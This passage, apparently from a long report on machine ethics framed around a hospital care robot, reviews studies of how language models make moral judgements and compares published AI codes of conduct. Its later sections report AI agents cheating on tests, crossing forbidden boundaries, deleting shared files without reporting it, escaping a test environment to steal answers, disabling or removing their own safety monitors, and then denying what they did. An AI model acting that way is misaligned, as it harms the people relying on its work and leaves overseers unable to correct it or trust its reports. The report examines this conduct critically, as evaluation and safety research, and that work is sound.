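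On easy questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama's probability of choosing the right action fell by 30 points after an unpleasant story. Most of the fall came from putting any story before the question, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones. Gemma's results more clearly resemble the effect of a mood. When it judged other people's everyday behaviour, unpleasant stories raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 compared with a neutral one.

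Llama and Gemma are tiny models, and a hospital would have little reason to use either. GPT-4.1 is much larger, but it also shifted by at least 10 points in the hard dilemmas. These results are compatible with the finding that noise doesn't change which considerations a model lists, because a model can list the same considerations and weigh them differently. A nurse in a bad mood can do the same when deciding whether to wake a patient.

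#### Fairness when nobody mentions race

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) suspected a fault with worse consequences, that models treat people fairly when a question mentions race or gender, because it then looks like a test of fairness, and less fairly otherwise. They gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas in three versions. One gave no details about who the people were, one stated their race and gender, and one included a logic puzzle that the model had to solve to work these out.

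They then counted how often models switched from favouring someone in the version without identities to deciding against that person when identities were included. These switches were 4.4 percentage points more common with the puzzle than with the plain label, while switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models nearly always solved the puzzle, so the difference wasn't simply due to mistakes about who was who. The effect was modest in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, largest in small models such as Ministral 8B and Qwen3 VL 8B, and reversed in GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 235B.

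A "harmful" decision here means one that is worse for the person described, whether or not it is wrong. Some of the people in the dilemmas had behaved badly, and a fair judge might well decide against them. Every racial group, including white people, did worse in the puzzle version, so the 4.4 points mostly measure a loss of favourable treatment rather than discrimination between groups. The study still gives a hospital good reason not to rely on tests that state a patient's race, because on the ward the robot would learn it from a name, an accent or a face.

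#### The same decision in different words

The most dramatic numbers come from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which studied models as agents that take actions instead of giving opinions. It put nine leading models into three simulated jobs. In one, the model worked in technical support and had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had already said she couldn't afford it.

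They didn't say which choice was right. They asked only whether each model's choices formed a coherent policy, which they defined by four conditions. Applied to the care robot, the conditions are roughly these:

1. It treats the same refusal in the same way, however someone words it.
2. As the danger of missing the medicine increases, it may switch from accepting the refusal to calling a nurse, but it doesn't switch back and forth.
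3. It doesn't make opposite choices at random when nothing has changed.
4. It never picks an option that everyone affected thinks is worse, when the people in charge have approved the better one.

Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of seriousness, and each model faced every combination 100 times. No model had a coherent policy in all three jobs. In the most extreme of 135 comparisons (nine models, three jobs and five levels of seriousness), changing the wording moved the rate at which a model chose an action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. The typical difference must be smaller, but a manufacturer can't know in advance which wording will matter.

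Lazar reports a similar test of the second condition, without the simulated jobs. The researchers wrote seven versions of a statement, each giving a stronger reason to prefer it than the one before, and checked whether models chose the stronger versions over a fixed alternative more often than the weaker ones. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for consistency, while a model without the later training that turns it into an assistant scored 10 per cent. This training therefore seems to make a model's values much more coherent, though not fully coherent.

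### Stated reasons and actual choices

A patient who asks the robot why it woke her deserves the real reason. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues asked whether models' choices fit the reasons they give. They put six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and sorted more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stage is fear of punishment, the fourth is respect for law and social order, and the highest two appeal to abstract principles. About half of adults are typically at the fourth stage and a fifth at the top two. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses.

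Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism because they think training has taught models to talk like people with mature principles. In most of the models, reasons and choices broadly matched. The mismatch was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers considered typical of lower stages.

The measure is doubtful, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife, and people at any stage may think he should or shouldn't. A model's reasons and choice would conflict more clearly if it called a patient's right to refuse a tablet decisive and then advised hiding the tablet in her yoghurt. Reasoning at the same stage about every dilemma isn't obviously a fault either. Kasat and colleagues find it suspicious because people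 vary more, but a good moral philosopher might be just as consistent.

They argue more convincingly when they cite earlier experiments, by Miles Turpin and others, in which models gave fluent explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. This is a problem for MoReBench too, because an excellent chain of moral reasoning earns full marks even if it had no effect on the model's decision.

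#### Who gets the kidney

In a study presented in June 2026, Hadi Hosseini and colleagues at Penn State asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, describes the results without naming the models. The patients differed in traits such as age, health, drinking habits and number of dependants, and members of the public had faced the same choices in earlier studies. The models tended to fixate on one factor, such as drinking, while people balanced several. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, the models rarely chose it, though people often did.

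Hosseini treats this as unwarranted confidence. Choosing a patient doesn't prove that a model is confident, because it can choose even when the decision is close. But if two patients have equally good claims, a coin toss gives each an equal chance, while a model that always counts drinking against people gives the drinker no chance. If all hospitals used the same model, the same kind of patient would lose at every one.

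Libert and colleagues count it as a fault if a model's choices are close to fifty-fifty, which seems to be the opposite complaint, but both can be right. A model that openly tosses a coin whenever two claims are equal has a consistent policy, and the patients can see that it is fair. If a model instead firmly recommends the first patient on Monday and the second on Tuesday, with a page of reasons each time, it is also choosing at random, but nobody can see this, including the surgeon.

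### Faults that people share

Irrelevant influences affect people too. Shaw and colleagues took their idea from experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute how much such experiments show. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists other influences on human verdicts, including how someone describes the outcome, how emotional the case is and how closely the people in it are related. Some of these may be good reasons rather than biases, since many people think they owe more to their mother than to a stranger.

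Models' faults differ somewhat from people's. According to the same paper, models mostly agree with people in clear cases but can exaggerate human biases in complicated ones. For instance, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that models preferred doing nothing to acting more strongly than people did. Some faults seem peculiar to models, such as changing a judgment because someone relabelled the options.

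Whether a human-like bias counts in a model's favour depends on what the model is for. A psychologist simulating an experiment needs a model with human biases, but a hospital doesn't, because a patient neglected by a robot is no better off if a nurse would have neglected her too. Kilov and colleagues argue similarly that a program wouldn't be good at mathematics just because it perfectly predicted people's answers to sums, including the errors they make because they believe division always makes a number smaller.

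But human faults do weaken the argument that a model swayed by irrelevant details isn't responding to moral reasons at all. A bad smell can sway a nurse too, yet most people would call that nurse competent but imperfect. Fragility tests are therefore better for measuring how competent a model is than for showing that it has no competence. To find out whether a model is less competent than a nurse, researchers would have to test nurses on the same cases with the same distractions. The kidney study made a similar comparison with the public, while Libert and colleagues deliberately used no human baseline.

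Lazar considers the objection that demanding coherence holds AI to a higher standard than people, who are seldom coherent. Lazar replies that other people and institutions keep human incoherence in check. On a ward, a colleague may notice that the nurse is in a bad mood and offer to take over, but possibly no one will notice that the robot's verdicts depend on whether the notes say "declined" or "refused". A bias that people share is also harder to train out of a model, because the people who rate its answers may see nothing wrong with the biased ones.

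Engineers can give the robot the same refusal in five wordings and send the case to a person if the answers differ. That would catch many of the faults described here, but not a bias that affects all five answers the same way.

### When something is at stake

Lazar distinguishes being able to recognise and understand reasons from being disposed to act on them. A model can have either without the other. Snoswell and colleagues say that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will behave accordingly. One small example is the chatbot that was far more generous to charity when asked directly than when it advised people on their own donations.

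A benchmark mostly measures understanding, because the model only has to give a good answer. On the ward, the robot would also have to handle other demands. Its manufacturer might have told it to limit its calls to the night nurse, another patient might be ringing, and its battery might be low. A model that chooses to call the nurse about a feverish patient in a test might not do so on the ward if that meant exceeding its limit for the night.

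Researchers can build such pressures into tests, and simulated jobs are a step in that direction. Of the 69 evaluations in Snoswell and colleagues' survey, only two let models act in a changing situation. But even in a good simulation, the chemical leaks and lost pensions aren't real, and a model that detects this may behave differently from one that doesn't. If Shafiei and colleagues are right that models are fairer when a question looks like a test of fairness, more realistic simulations would help, but nobody could be sure they were realistic enough.

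Hospitals have the same problem with nurses. They deal with it by supervising students on a ward and watching what they do when a patient's health depends on it, rather than by setting a longer exam.

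## How deployed systems are instructed and how they behave

Companies that develop language models now publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and they train the models towards that behaviour. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT. These documents are the nearest thing to a performance standard for machines already in wide use.

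### Two codes of conduct

The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). An earlier version was basically a list of principles. The Decoder reports that Anthropic changed its approach because it concluded that models need to understand why certain behaviour matters to handle situations that no rule covers.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and a chain of command gives priority to instructions from OpenAI, then developers (the businesses that build products on the model), then users.

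| | Claude's constitution | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out absolutely | A short list of "hard constraints", such as serious help with a biological weapons attack | "Red lines", such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse or mass surveillance, and other rules that nobody can override |
| Left to judgement | Most ethical decisions, including how to weigh values that conflict | What people really want, and what to do where instructions run out |
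| Human model of good conduct | A good, wise and virtuous person | A conscientious employee (in the 2025 version) |
| Limit set by human oversight | Claude must not undermine it, even for ethical reasons | GPT must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown |

The red lines come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares that version with the new one and reports that the red lines are the same and the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged.

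The absolute rules are mostly prohibitions, so a model can usually obey them by refusing. The 2025 Spec told models to do nothing if two of the highest rules conflicted. Doing nothing is sensible when someone asks a chatbot about nerve gas, but a care robot that did nothing on a ward might break none of these rules while the feverish patient died for lack of her heart medicine. Most of what a hospital wants from the robot therefore depends on what the rules leave to its judgement.

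Suppose the hospital, as the developer, has told the robot to call the night nurse no more than three times a night, and the feverish patient refuses her medicine after the third call. OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, so the robot should presumably call again, as a conscientious employee would, because the hospital can't have meant the limit to apply to an emergency. Anthropic would probably want the same, though for a slightly different reason, since a good person would call because the patient might die.

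The two models of conduct differ when the hospital really does want something bad. Suppose it tells the robot to hide tablets in patients' yoghurt. Under the 2025 Spec, the robot should act like a conscientious employee, who may politely object but should respect the hospital's final decision unless a higher rule forbids the act. That version also bars models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, for example by reporting an employer on their own initiative. A virtuous person might feel obliged to do more than object. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as deontological rules of action and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

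*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends OpenAI's more modest approach. The company writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It argues that if models decided which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions for a vast number of people. For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without asking for an ethical justification. This is a good argument against lecturing people, but OpenAI can't avoid moral judgements altogether, because it chose the red lines and the default behaviour.

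The new Spec also warns models against deciding what someone "really" wants. A model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has made. This is good guidance for a robot whose patient has refused a tablet because it makes her dizzy. The robot should tell her what may happen if she misses the tablet, and then accept her answer. The guidance is less helpful with the feverish patient, who can't reconsider until the fever goes down.

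Whoever writes a standard can build their own interests into it. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, praises the constitution's openness but notes that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of users' interests. The 2025 Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. A hospital's code of conduct also protects the hospital, but nurses answer to a profession that the hospital doesn't control as well.

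### Oversight above ethics

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how far a model may act on its own moral judgement. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the new Spec has a section telling models to remain correctable and to make errors and risks visible. Mowshowitz adds that they should report disagreements with human decisions. Anthropic explains the conflict between this kind of safety and a model's ethics more fully. In *Claude's new constitution*, it asks Claude to put safety above even its ethics for now, because training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or bad values.

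This rule would sometimes make a good robot behave worse. If a doctor wrongly told it to stop checking on a patient, it could object but couldn't keep checking in secret. But a robot with bad values might be just as sure of itself, and we can't reliably tell the two robots apart with present tests. Accepting correction does little harm when the doctor is usually right or someone can repair the mistake, and it prevents a disaster when the robot is badly wrong. The case for the rule will weaken if researchers develop better tests of moral competence. It is already weak when the person giving the orders is doing wrong.

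Some people think Anthropic has chosen the riskier approach. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reports the view that training a model to have long-term goals makes it easier for the model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions would have less reason to do so, but it would also have less reason to refuse a cruel order that its rules didn't cover.

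In Moor's classification, a model that never helps with a bioweapon because training has fixed that response is an implicit ethical agent. The rest of Anthropic's constitution describes an explicit ethical agent, because Claude is supposed to identify the values at stake and weigh them. TechBriefly's *Anthropic revises Claude's constitution with 80 new pages of AI ethics* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic writes that it is less interested in Claude's "ethical theorizing" than in its ethical practice. Claude still fits Moor's explicit category, because weighing values doesn't require a theory. A nurse can weigh a patient's health against the patient's wishes without having one. The behaviour Anthropic asks for doesn't require the consciousness or free will of a full ethical agent, although the word "virtuous" suggests such an agent.

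OpenAI's Model Spec describes a more limited explicit ethical agent. GPT has to reason about harm, honesty and people's agency, but in many conflicts it has to work out who has authority and what they intended. Both documents describe how the companies hope their models will behave. Whether a given model is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense depends on whether its stated considerations actually produce its decisions.

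Neither company says how often a model may fall short. Both combine a ban on some serious wrongs with a human ideal, so their standard is a mixture of the four standards that a hospital might choose from. OpenAI says it usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version. In March it had said that such gaps can arise because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches the wrong thing or misses rare situations, or because a model learns to give the right answers for unintended reasons. A hospital would therefore have to observe a robot's conduct to find out how it behaves.

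### What the agents did

Most of the available figures concern cheating by agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Researchers usually call this cheating reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without doing it properly. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table combines some of the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026).

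| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan ran every version of a scenario five times and counted both fooling the scorer and crossing a forbidden boundary as cheating (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The robot on the ward would do something similar if it threw out another patient's medicine to make room in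 the cupboard and told nobody.

Other tests have found more cheating, even by leading models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which auditors checked each of the 1,518 attempts. The models cheated in 33.0 per cent of attempts without any instruction against it, and in 8.5 per cent under the strictest instruction, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. For four models, an instruction not to cheat made cheating more common.

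The drop suggests that unclear rules explain much of what the auditors counted as cheating. They can't explain the remaining 8.5 per cent, because by then the models had an explicit list. The study also shows how much the measured rate depends on the tasks and on how closely auditors check the logs. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of the logs it checked from the same benchmark.

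Some agents have also misbehaved outside the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

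Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, both from October 2026, report that in July an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, so it may have done no harm, but a false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. The police objected that it took two months for anyone to detect the tip and tell them.

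OpenAI's agents have done similar things. In July, a group of them escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions another agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The denial may be the more serious wrong, because an agent that oversteps is harder to correct when it gives a false account of what it did.

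Users report a different mixture of faults. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has published 3,607 complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. According to the site's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the largest category is overeagerness, with 43 per cent of the reports, and only 6 per cent concern reward hacking. The site rates 3.4 per cent of the incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and nearly four-fifths as minor or negligible. Nobody has verified these reports, and they don't show how often agents fail, because the site can't count the tasks that went well. They do suggest that a benchmark for cheating misses much of what bothers people. For example, a care robot could score well on honesty but still wake patients all night to offer help they hadn't asked for.

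### Whether 0.8 per cent is low

In a million tasks like those in Gray Swan's test, agents would be expected to cheat in 8,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, and in 628,000 at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%.

Whether 8,000 is acceptable depends partly on what people would have done. If people cheated on 2 per cent of the same tasks, they would cheat 20,000 times, and using the agents would prevent 12,000 wrongs. At 0.1 per cent, people would cheat 1,000 times, and the agents would add 7,000. Gray Swan's tracker contains no human results, so nobody can tell from it which rate is closer to the truth. A fair comparison would give employees the same tasks, instructions and opportunities to cheat, but it would be hard to reproduce the fear of losing their jobs that helps keep them honest.

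The large total doesn't by itself make the rate worse, because people's wrongs add up too. But agents also make work cheap. If companies then order ten million tasks instead of one million, an agent with the 0.8 per cent rate will cheat 80,000 times, more than the people in the first example. The nine million extra tasks presumably benefit somebody, though.

An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A rate of 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats 0.8 per cent of the time in each, or 20 per cent of the time in one and never in the other 24. If that one scenario resembled recording whether patients had taken their medicine, a hospital would have to reject the agent whatever its average.

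The hospital also cannot assume that the 8,000 wrongs would be spread evenly, because agents may copy one another's cheating. If each task were independent, the total for a million tasks would nearly always be between about 7,800 and 8,200, and a manager could plan for it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models, in which agents could see what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

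A group of care robots that shared their notes might therefore behave perfectly for months and then all start to record doses they hadn't given. Testing robots one at a time wouldn't reveal this. Vaid's results also mean that correcting the robot that cheated isn't enough if the others can still see its false record, so the hospital would have to remove that record from the shared notes too.

The kind of failure matters as much as the number. A hospital might forgive a nurse who honestly misjudged eight refusals in a thousand, but it would probably dismiss one who falsified eight records in a thousand, partly because nurses and doctors rely on the records to find other mistakes. If the robot falsely records that the feverish patient took her tablet, nobody will check on her. A robot should therefore be held to a much lower rate of cheating than of honest error, and a hospital that added the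 two together would miss the difference.

Low-stakes cheating may also be a warning, an idea stated in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Vaid offers some support: 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat at a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. That shows cheating spreading from one task to another, but not from trivial tasks to grave ones. People who take pens home from the office don't usually falsify medical records. Researchers could test whether models make the same distinction by keeping the opportunity to cheat the same and raising the harm that cheating would do.

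### Faults from people and faults from training

Allen, Varner and Zinser worried that a machine would pick up bad conduct by imitating people, and some of the observed faults fit this explanation. People often deny what they have done when caught, and language models learn from a great deal of text in which people do this. The prejudice in Delphi's verdicts plausibly comes from imitation too.

Reward hacking probably comes more from a later stage of development, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model when it achieves a desired result. If an automatic check can't distinguish a real solution from a fake one, it rewards both, and the model becomes more likely to produce fakes, even if it has never read about anyone cheating. InternetUA links the problem to this kind of training and mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned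 to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Working around restrictions could have a similar origin. A model that has earned rewards by getting past error messages and missing files may treat a prohibition as one more obstacle. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI considered a similar explanation for agents that weakened their own monitoring. The company thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

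Many faults must come from both imitation of human writing and reinforcement learning. Flattery is common in human writing, and models also learn it when raters prefer answers that agree with them. Engineers could get some evidence about a fault's cause by running the same scenarios on a model before and after reinforcement learning. If the model cheated only afterwards, imitation couldn't be the whole explanation. The comparison would be imperfect, because a model without the later training may be too incompetent to attempt the task.

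The remedy for a fault depends on its cause. Better examples might help with faults inherited from humans, but a model trained only on morally exemplary writing could still learn to cheat from a badly designed scoring system. Allen, Varner and Zinser's argument therefore needs to be extended to cover faults that these agents may have acquired without any human example.

### Who should decide

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should ever leave to AI. Axios started the dispute with *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, which reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

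Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours giving up human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, is different from one that governs society. Axios stood by its report.

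These positions are closer than they appear in headlines. Someone can predict that people will hand over more decisions without wanting that to happen, and can want to hand over some decisions while keeping the power to take them back. The employees' reported view goes further than Amodei's because it covers what people should do with a superintelligent machine. Some machine ethicists have hoped that machines would reason better than people. Even if a superintelligent machine did, people could still have good reason to decide for themselves, as Moor said of choosing their meals.

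Amodei's distinction is useful, but the care robot's decisions fall on both sides of it. Deciding whether to ask one patient again is a task, but when the same model makes that decision on every ward, it also sets a policy, which a legislature or medical council might expect to do. People could keep control of the policy while the robot handled individual cases if they decided how much weight to give refusals, inspected the results, and could change the rule or switch the robot off. That arrangement depends on the robot stopping when it meets a restriction, and Claude failed to do this in most of the incidents Anthropic reported.
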